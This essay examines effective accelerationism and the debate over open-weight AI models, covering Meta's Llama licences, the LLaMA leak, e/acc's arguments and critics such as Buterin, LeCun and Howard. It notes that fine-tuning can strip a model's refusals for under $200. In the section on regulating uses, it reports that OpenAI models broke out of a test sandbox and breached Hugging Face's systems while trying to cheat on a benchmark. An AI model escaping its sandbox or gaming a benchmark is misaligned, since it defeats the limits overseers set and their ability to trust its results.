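# Effective accelerationism and the case for open-weight AI models

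## What open weights are and how e/acc took up their cause

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want companies and researchers to build artificial intelligence faster, and they oppose central control of it by governments or a few large firms. Much of their practical argument concerns model weights, the files that hold what an AI system has learned. Several leading developers keep these files private, while others, including Meta, let anyone download them. E/acc's members regard these open-weight releases as a safeguard against a monopoly on advanced AI. Their opponents reply that the releases spread dangerous abilities and that nobody can recall a model afterwards.

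### What weights are

A language model such as Meta's Llama takes in a sequence of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model calculates each prediction from its input. During training, the developer feeds the model text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After training, they stay fixed. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the largest of the first Llama models had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

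So the expensive part of an AI system is a file, which is easy to copy but harder to use. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) proposes running it at home on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is a lot of equipment for a hobbyist but very little for a business or a government department.

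### Three kinds of access

With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). TIME, reporting on a Llama release in July 2024, noted that this lets OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic monitor how people use their models and bar bad actors. The developer can also refuse a particular request, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. Users cannot run the model privately, look inside it or pass it on. They may still be able to do some fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT, but only on its own servers and with data that its rules permit.

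An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on a computer with no internet connection, so the developer doesn't see their questions or the answers. They can also examine what happens inside the model as it works, fine-tune it for any purpose and share the result, within the limits of a licence. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a version of Llama without the original safeguards, and say that removing such safeguards costs less than $200.

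The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of the powers that a closed developer has. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it can sue people who break the licence if it can identify them. It has to take any other measures against misuse before the release, which is why Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training that the closed version had not received.

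Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also includes the training code, the data or adequate information about it, and a licence under which anyone may study, change and reuse the whole. Nobel and colleagues use Llama 2 to show why the data matters. An outside engineer could fine-tune Llama 2 but could not have turned it into a rival to Llama 3, because a larger model or a different architecture (the way the model's parts connect) needs training from the beginning, which requires the data. Nobody can work back from the weights to the data. By contrast, Apple could build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from other people's open-source software because it had the source code and not just the finished programs.

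A developer that publishes everything is no more able to monitor or withdraw its model than one that publishes only the weights, but it also gives up its advantage in making the next version. Open weights alone therefore decentralize AI only partly, because they spread the use of a model widely but let the company that trained it decide what its successor will look like.

### Llama's licence and releases

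Meta has long described Llama as open source, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has long disputed it. The definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. When Llama 2 came out in July 2023, the Initiative responded with *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which accused Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023), an app or service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models. The user threshold affects very few companies, but they are among those with the means to compete with Meta.

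The licence for Llama 3.2, from 2024, had similar problems. Nobel and colleagues compared it with the definition clause by clause and objected to the 700-million limit, a list of prohibited uses, and terms that changed when a developer built the model into a product. They thought Meta could fix most of this with small changes to the wording. The missing training data was harder to fix, because open-source software has to come in the form that a programmer would prefer for modifying it, and weights alone do not meet that test. The Initiative extended its own verdict to the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. A reader later complained on its forum that Llama 4's licence excluded Europeans from the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

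Meta's main releases run as follows:

- February 2023: LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, for approved researchers and noncommercial use only.
- July 2023: Llama 2, which businesses could use under the conditions above.
- April 2024: Llama 3, with versions 3.1 and 3.2 in July and September.
- April 2025: Llama 4, in two versions named Scout and Maverick, the last of the Llama family.
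- April 2026: Muse Spark, a closed model and, in the view of Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), a clean break from Llama.
- August 2026: Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a home computer. Meta released its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported.
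- October 2026: Muse Spark Open, Meta's latest open-weight release, under the company's own Muse Model License.

Meta's newest model, the small Muse Ember of November 2026, is again a service, offered through the company's API (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Meta also no longer leads in open weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by some distance, but placed it behind two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

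Lambert was also unhappy with the Muse licence because he found in it nearly every restriction he had criticized in earlier licences. Products have to display the words "Built with Muse". Companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses. All these terms also apply to the model's outputs and to any models derived from it. He expected many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

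If he is right, the dispute over the term "open source" matters more for competition than for safety. A large company has lawyers and will respect the licence, but someone who wants to misuse the model has the same file and can ignore the terms.

### The origins of e/acc

The earliest known trace of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users, among them Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos) and bayeslord. Beff announced the movement in a tweet that month, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that some readers liked the idea and others didn't know what it meant. Longer essays followed on the newsletter platform Substack, the first in July 2022, according to Studio Dirt.

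The name "effective accelerationism" was a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The second word comes from accelerationism, an older body of thought that owes most to the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism and technology as a process with its own momentum. The founders of e/acc adopted this view and cheered the process on.

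Beff set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He describes life as matter that has organized itself to capture energy, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that does the same on a larger scale. He argues that people should help this process along and distrust anyone who tries to steer it from above. He is generally hostile to top-down control and favors many competing experiments. The notes do not mention model weights, but someone who holds these views could easily come to want the weights of AI models in as many hands as possible.

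In a Twitter Space (a live audio conversation) in March 2023, the founders gave a more personal account of how they began. It survives as a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. They recalled talking in the small hours to audiences of five to twenty people. Beff had wanted to give talented engineers something more cheerful to believe in than the end of the world. Part of bayeslord's motive was political. He took the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to recommend global surveillance and world government, though he admitted to paraphrasing it very loosely, and he feared that people with money and influence were moving in that direction.

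Beff remained anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had also co-founded Extropic, a start-up developing new AI hardware, so he had a commercial interest in the faster progress he was recommending. By then e/acc had a far more powerful supporter in Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in technology companies. During the Space, Andreessen had wondered aloud whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He said that society needs more technology and growth as quickly as possible, and Beff assured him that this was exactly e/acc. Andreessen later added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile, and in October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers took for a statement of the movement's beliefs.

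### The leak of LLaMA

When Meta announced the first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, it said it would consider applications for access case by case, from academics and from people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories, in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind to have reached the public, and warned that misuse had become more likely.

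*Runaway LLaMA* reports that the link pointed to the entire package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. LLaMA had become an open-weight model in practice, regardless of its licence. On 10 March a programmer named Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Meta now lists llama.cpp among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open.

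The Space with Andreessen seems to have taken place on the day of the leak, since Amjad Masad, the head of the coding platform Replit, mentions in it that the weights had gone onto BitTorrent that day. Masad was delighted. According to the diyhpl.us transcript, he wanted more such leaks and thought it impossible to lock down models that people could share this way. He also regretted that programmers still had no good open large language model to tinker with. Beff, too, liked the idea of a culture in which people share weights by torrent.

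When Andreessen asked what the leak would change over the following twelve months, bayeslord was more guarded. He considered the leak a step towards what he called alpha dissipation, in which AI abilities spread so widely that they give nobody much of an advantage, but he could not tell how much LLaMA would add to the models people already had.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, wrote to Meta that June that the leak was regrettable but predictable, and objected that the full model was now available to anyone in the world, without monitoring (U.S. Senate, 2023). Masad and the senators agreed that Meta could no longer choose who used LLaMA or see what they did with it. Masad thought the public was better off without such a gatekeeper, and the senators disagreed.

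## Why e/acc holds that open weights prevent centralized control

Masad disliked gatekeepers mostly on instinct. E/acc's founders had a longer argument, but it is spread across the 2022 notes, the March 2023 Space and the interviews Guillaume Verdon gave after Forbes identified him as Beff Jezos. They hold that a society adapts faster when many people try different things, and that it survives bad leadership better when no single body is in charge. They want open models to stay close behind the closed ones so that no company gains a large lead. They also fear that if a government and a few companies hold all the strong models, everyone else will have no way to resist them.

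### Variance and fitness

Beff's notes use a result from population genetics, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In biology, fitness means roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves. As the notes state the theorem, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs among its members.

In a population where half the members have fitness 1.0 and half have 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.1. Each half lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1 of the population, about 54.5%, which raises the mean to about 1.109. The gain of 0.009 equals the variance divided by the old mean (0.01/1.1). If the population had only one type, the variance would be zero and the mean wouldn't rise.

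Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and products. In the Space, according to the diyhpl.us transcript, he said that anyone who wants speed has to embrace variance, and that people who want control suppress it because uniform things are easier to manage. He granted that variance also increases the potential downside, but still told developers to "stop neutering your models". His example was the pandemic, when China imposed one policy nationwide while each American state chose its own. He thought the states had therefore found a reasonable compromise much sooner. By the same reasoning, an open-weight release is useful because thousands of people can fine-tune the model in directions its developer would not have tried or would have forbidden.

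The notes don't mention that selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the example, the fitter type makes up about 90% of the population after twelve generations, and the gain per generation has fallen to 0.003. A market can likewise end up with one dominant firm, so competition alone doesn't protect against monopoly. Someone has to keep supplying new variants. Open weights do supply them, but the variety is limited. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 differ in tone, skills and how readily they refuse requests, but they all start from Meta's training and inherit many of its faults.

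The word "fitness" is a bigger problem. Suppose the two types are chatbots. The one with fitness 1.0 gives honest advice, and the one with fitness 1.2 flatters its users, so they come back more often. The calculation is the same as before, but the users end up with worse advice. Fisher's theorem describes what spreads, and what spreads is good for people only if their choices as customers reward what is good for them. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traced the whole dispute over e/acc to whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets".

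The notes offer little reassurance here, because Verdon measures success by the capture and use of energy and says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. He does argue that "zombie" intelligences, which think without being conscious, would lose out to conscious ones. Even if he is right, that would protect consciousness in general, not humans in particular. One reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The parody seems fair, because physics may favour an outcome without giving anyone a reason to want it. The variance argument is still a good case for letting many people experiment, provided that the results are judged by something other than growth.

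### Fault tolerance

Verdon also objects that central control breaks easily. The notes describe society as a hierarchy and warn that top-down control cannot cope with the corruption of its "root nodes", the people or bodies at the top. Information also degrades on its way up, so even honest leaders act on poor information.

Verdon compares this with error correction in quantum computing, his old field. Qubits, the units a quantum computer calculates with, are easily disturbed. Engineers therefore spread the information in one qubit over many, so that when a few go wrong, the rest hold enough to find and correct the error. He would like society to spread knowledge and power in the same way. A central controller concentrates them, which makes it a target for capture because whoever takes it over gets everything it controls.

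A simpler case shows how much redundancy can help. One official might make the wrong decision 10% of the time. If three such officials decide by majority and their mistakes are independent, the group is wrong 2.8% of the time, because at least two of them have to err at once.

Verdon had some experience of being a single point of failure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says the journalists who identified him had contacted his investors, and complains that people who want to silence him now know where to apply pressure.

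But the 2.8% figure holds only if the officials make mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same bad report, the majority is no better than one of them. Copies of an open-weight model have the same problem. Every copy is the same file, so an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one can manipulate the others. Error correction also requires fixing the errors, and no developer can force a fix on copies it has already released.

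Open weights therefore protect against a company or government withdrawing, censoring or quietly altering a model, which is the failure e/acc worries about most. The argument is sound on this point, since taking control of Meta after LLaMA leaked would not have let anyone withdraw the model. It is weaker for models that have not yet been released, because whoever takes control of a company can decide not to release them.

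### Alpha dissipation and the length of the lead

In finance, "alpha" is the return an investor earns beyond the market's, and it tends to disappear once others copy the trade. Bayeslord's "alpha dissipation" applies the same idea to AI. Verdon similarly hopes that open models will trail closed ones closely enough to keep the whole system near equilibrium. Open models don't have to be the best for this to work. A company with a short lead can charge more for its product, but it will struggle to dictate terms to people who expect to have the same abilities in a few months.

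The gap between open and closed models is now small enough to make this plausible. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at about four months, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

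Mozilla reached a similar figure using data from METR, an organization that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, in hours. Open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of tasks that closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months, so the leading closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

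Such numbers have limits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark is specific to its period. Comparisons of public models also miss whatever a company has kept private.

Still, Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming and other multi-step work that earned Anthropic its revenue. They report anxiety that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading labs' profit margins. That would be alpha dissipation in commercial terms, roughly as bayeslord described it.

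Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, doubts that the balance would last. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he explained that faster-than-exponential growth turns a small lead into a large one, whereas if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same.

Two cases show the effect when open models always trail the leader by six months. In the first, ability doubles every six months. In the second, ability grows as 1/(T−t), where t is the present and T is the date at which ability would rise without limit, so the leader's ability divided by the follower's is (T−t+6)/(T−t), with time in months.

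| Months left before T | Leader's ratio, exponential growth | Leader's ratio, growth as 1/(T−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |

Two years before T, the faster curve looks harmless, and open models seem even closer to the leader than in the exponential case. A month before T, the same six-month lag leaves them with a seventh of the leader's ability. To keep the leader at 1.25 times their ability at that point, open developers would have to be about a week behind.

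Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, perhaps an algorithm or a discovery that multiplies computing power a hundredfold. The first company to find it uses it to make all the other discoveries before anyone else. This scenario doesn't require technology to reach infinity, which no real technology does. He asked whether one should really expect "a bunch of horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

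Mozilla's figures show steady doubling, the kind of growth that suits e/acc's argument. They can't rule out Buterin's case, because the two curves look much alike until late. But his objection doesn't favour closed models. If closing the weights stretched the lag from six months to twelve, the ratio a month before T would be 13 instead of 7. He argues that openness shortens a lead but may still fail to prevent one company from winning.

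### The cartel and the Second Amendment

E/acc fears that regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, will lead to a "government backed AI cartel". In this view, established laboratories warn of catastrophe, the government responds with requirements that only they can afford to meet, and it then has only a handful of firms to pressure. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his movement wanted to expose such manoeuvres by the leading companies, and that talk of doom might be serving them. In the Space, he had described the stakes as control over "information pipes" such as search engines, social media and ChatGPT, and through them over what people think. The proposed remedy is a "separation of AI and state".

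The suspicion is partly reasonable, because a company that would profit from a rule has a motive to exaggerate the danger behind it. But the danger may still be real, and the rule may be good even though it benefits the company. A cartel can also form without a government's help. In Mozilla's report, closed models held the top four places in a widely used ranking in September 2026, and the cost of training explains that at least as well as regulation does.

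In the title of its interview with Guillaume Verdon, the libertarian magazine Reason asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The US Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms, which some of its defenders value as a check on tyranny. The analogous argument for AI is that citizens should own capable models in case a government or company uses its own against them. A person with a private model could look for security flaws in their own software, check official claims or contest an automated decision without needing permission from that government or company.

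This argument supports some access better than it supports equal power. A rifle works about equally well for anyone who can shoot, but a model's usefulness depends on how much computing power its owner can buy. Someone with a pair of desktop computers might run one copy of a large open model, slowly, while a government could run thousands of copies on a single problem. Another obvious objection to the comparison is that people use guns to hurt one another.

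### Buterin's alternative

Buterin shares much of this fear of concentrated power, though he disagrees with e/acc. In *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has made life vastly better but insisted that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and that the pursuit of profit would not find the right direction on its own. He described to 80,000 Hours his picture of a boy on a forking road with a bear behind him, who will die if he stands still or takes the wrong fork. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at 8 or 9%.

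Buterin's programme is d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic. Reviewing the idea a year later, Buterin (2025) defined it as speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm, and that spread power instead of handing it to a small elite. His examples included open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, the system by which users of X attach corrections to posts.

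d/acc shares e/acc's optimism and its distrust of a single controller, but rejects the idea that faster progress is good in every technology. It also leaves room for the state. Bitcoinist reported that Buterin, in the same 2025 essay, wanted strong liability rules and regulatory safeguards because accelerating the good technologies would not be enough.

Vitalik Buterin and Beff Jezos debated in March 2026 on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) presents the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. It spends about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, then turns to whether AI should slow down.

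In their writing, Verdon and Buterin disagree most sharply about steering society. Verdon's notes call accurate control of a society practically impossible, since it is chaotic and nobody can observe all of it. Buterin thinks people have to choose a direction deliberately. Verdon's view is in tension with his campaigning for open weights, which is an attempt to steer society and presumably reflects a belief that steering can work.

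More recently, Buterin has moved closer to the cartel argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues against a plan defended by the writer Scott Alexander, in which the most safety-minded companies race ahead, pause near the dangerous point to make their AI safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. He considers this functionally the same as a plain nationalist race, since in both cases one group decides it is the good side and must win. If several laboratories reasoned this way, each would see the others as a threat.

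Buterin also sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes his reasoning that public weights can reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools. He does not expect open weights to keep competition balanced on their own, and wants them combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

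### Who owns the computers

During the Space in March 2023, the founders disagreed about where AI was heading. Verdon expected AI to move from central clusters, the large groups of linked machines in data centres, to models that people run locally. Bayeslord said that AI would become centralized if scaling continued.

Scaling did continue, and for the strongest models bayeslord was closer to the truth. Buterin remarked in 2024 that people had gone from spending a hundred dollars on training to spending a billion. Few organizations can afford that. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from 2025 and 2026. Five Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu) made nine of them, and OpenAI made the other. E/acc's check on concentrated power therefore depends on a few companies continuing to give their work away, and a government could tell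 them to stop. Companies can also change their minds quickly, as Meta did when it switched to a closed model in April 2026.

Verdon's prediction has come true for smaller models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. But much open-model use still runs in data centres. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Its customers are freer than users of a closed model because they can take the same weights to another host. But they still depend on somebody else's machines, and a government could restrict AI by targeting chips and data centres, without restricting the weights.

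Verdon's company, Extropic, addresses this problem. Reason introduced Extropic's work as a way to keep advanced AI beyond the control of any single corporation or government. Verdon says that after leaving Google he moved in with his parents, bought about $100,000 worth of GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) and started building. By the time of the Reason interview, Extropic had raised about $14 million in seed funding for its chip.

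That may well be his sincere aim, but it is also a sales pitch. A new chip maker needs customers outside the largest laboratories, and they can run a strong model on its hardware only if they can get the weights. Verdon therefore has a financial reason to favour open releases, much as he suspects the closed laboratories have one to favour regulation. These motives don't weaken either side's arguments. If Extropic's chips turn out cheap and efficient, AI would depend less on large data centres, but the chips would still come from one company, which a government could regulate or a larger rival could buy.

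## Where LeCun, Meta and other advocates agree with e/acc and where they differ

Most people who defend open weights don't rely on Fisher's theorem or analogies with qubits. Yann LeCun, the best known of them, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company released the Llama models. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP called effective accelerationism a mantra that LeCun and Marc Andreessen were both espousing. That description fits Andreessen reasonably well, but LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and the programmer Jeremy Howard favor open models for other reasons, which affect how far each of them would go in supporting a release.

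### Four cases for open models

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun predicts that people will soon get nearly everything they read or look up through AI assistants. He says no assistant can be free of bias, because people disagree about what bias is. He argues that democracies therefore need a variety of assistants, just as they need a free and varied press. Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can fine-tune one. He mentions a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague who wants to give people in Senegal medical information in their own languages.

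LeCun's argument from variety assumes less than Verdon's argument from variance. Verdon wants many variants so that the fittest can spread, whereas a Senegalese health assistant is useful even if no one outside Senegal uses it. But variety alone is not a reason to release the very strongest models, because a model a year behind the best could still answer questions in Wolof. LeCun seemed to accept this in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), where he told a Senate committee that not every model can or should be open.

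In July 2024 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", in which he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He also wrote that Meta, unlike the closed laboratories, did not rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue. LeCun had told Fridman that Meta needs a strong model anyway, for instance to take pizza orders on WhatsApp for small businesses that pay for the service, and that Meta benefits if outsiders improve the model or build something good with it.

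The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation from doubters, who thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free product. Both explanations could be true, since a company that is behind has little to lose when the leaders' product becomes cheap.

The safety argument in Zuckerberg's letter is nearly the opposite of e/acc's. He wanted AI to be widespread so that larger actors could check the power of smaller bad ones, much as Meta's systems catch abuse on its social networks. He also wanted leading companies to work closely with the US government. Verdon wants small actors to be able to check large ones, and he wants AI and the state kept apart.

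Andreessen is much closer to e/acc. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He compared worried AI researchers to the Baptists and companies that want regulation to the bootleggers, and warned of a government-protected cartel. He concluded that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, because it competes with the would-be cartel.

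Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches programmers deep learning, made the most careful of the four arguments. He does not assume that AI is safe. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he asks what would follow if it became dangerously powerful and governments licensed its development:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
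2. Regulators who insist on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service.
3. The few people with the full model then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.
4. Everyone who cares about money or power tries to get the full model, either by spending the $100 million or so that training cost at the time or by bribery, blackmail and theft.

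Howard says that licensing would concentrate power to a disastrous degree and that it could not stop models from spreading. He means that the rich and the unscrupulous would get the models while law-abiding people would not. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it depends on models leaking to thieves more readily than to the public. That did not happen with LLaMA, which leaked to everyone within a week.

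### Physics, markets and human control

None of the four derives the case for open models from thermodynamics, as Verdon tries to do for a whole politics in his notes. Andreessen comes closest. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, endorses accelerationism by name and wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". He also lists Beff Jezos (Verdon) and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints", along with figures such as Ada Lovelace. But he insists that the machine works for people, and that they will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Verdon professes no special loyalty to biological life in his notes, so even e/acc's most powerful supporter disagrees with its founder on this point.

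LeCun's reaction to the manifesto best indicates where he stood. His posts on X from late 2023 survive in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. He called the manifesto a good piece and wrote that one could "subscribe to the main tenets" without accepting every detail. Soon afterwards he recommended a critique of its libertarianism and added that markets need regulation. He described himself as a humanist and a techno-optimist, and wrote, "I am not anti-regulation." He was an ally of e/acc on open models, but these posts give no reason to call him a member.

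In one exchange that shows the difference, another user wrote that the market would domesticate AI as breeders had domesticated dogs. LeCun agreed that there would be huge pressure to get rid of badly behaved systems, but he expected it to come from customers "and regulators".

Andreessen and Howard disagree more deeply about markets. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, which implies that AI will stay competitive if governments keep out. Howard expects concentration even without a licensing board, because companies use their best models to build better ones, and Google also has its own chips, data centres and a constant supply of user data. The high cost of training frontier models supports his view. If he is right, keeping governments out is not enough, and somebody has to keep supplying rivals with models they could not have trained themselves.

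LeCun also differs from e/acc on what the technology can do. He expects superhuman AI, under human control, but doesn't think language models will lead to it. He told Fridman that they can barely understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, all of which intelligence requires. He also thinks text provides too little information. A training set of 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, comes to 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, roughly 50 times as much.

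Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so counting bytes understates how much a model can learn from it. His objection looks stronger now, because the leading models complete programming tasks that take people many hours, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some kind of planning. In a later speech to the UN's Open Source Week, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He still considers language models "not very smart" elsewhere.

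If LeCun is wrong about this, he has less reason to be confident that the models are safe to release, because his confidence rests partly on their being limited. His argument for a variety of assistants is unaffected.

### Regulating uses instead of research

LeCun and Howard agree that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave research and development alone. E/acc's founders, who are hostile to control from above, do not much like this rule. Under it, a hospital that deploys a diagnostic system would have to show that the system works, but nobody would need permission to train the underlying model. Howard would also make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In his Senate testimony, LeCun went further and welcomed common standards for transparency and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

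Both men suspected the motives of people who wanted more than this. Fortune (2023) reported that LeCun believed companies supporting a licensing scheme wanted to quash open-source competitors. By October he was accusing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He conceded in a post that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

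This simple rule depends on a distinction between developing a model and using it that is less clear than Howard suggests. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment, during a test and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Howard could reply that testing is a use, but then regulating use would also mean regulating much of what happens in the laboratory, and the rule would protect less research than its supporters hope.

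### SB 1047 and the AI Action Plan

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would instead have regulated development. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

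Nobody can shut down other people's copies of an open model, so amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers still had some responsibility for modified versions unless the person modifying them had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, and removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. Meta, LeCun and Andreessen's firm all opposed the bill. LeCun's rule explains much of the objection, because the bill held developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

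OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill. Their opposition fits poorly with e/acc's theory of a government-backed cartel, which implies that the big closed laboratories should have welcomed it. Anthropic came closest to fitting the theory when it judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as the coalition wanted, but he did not endorse its whole argument. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone deployed them in risky settings, which agrees with LeCun. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, which gives little reason to leave open models unregulated.

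The federal government was friendlier. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, let developers choose between open and closed release and promised a supportive environment for open models, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It justified this support by national interest, arguing that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values".

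LeCun had made a similar case to the Senate in 2023, saying that openness would help America lead and spread its values. At the UN in 2026, he described dependence on a handful of American and Chinese companies as a danger to democracy and culture. An open model from California can partly serve both purposes, because foreigners can modify it. But a government that supports open weights to spread its own values will be much less enthusiastic about them when the best ones come from abroad.

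### The letter of July 2026

The Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the US administration then weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

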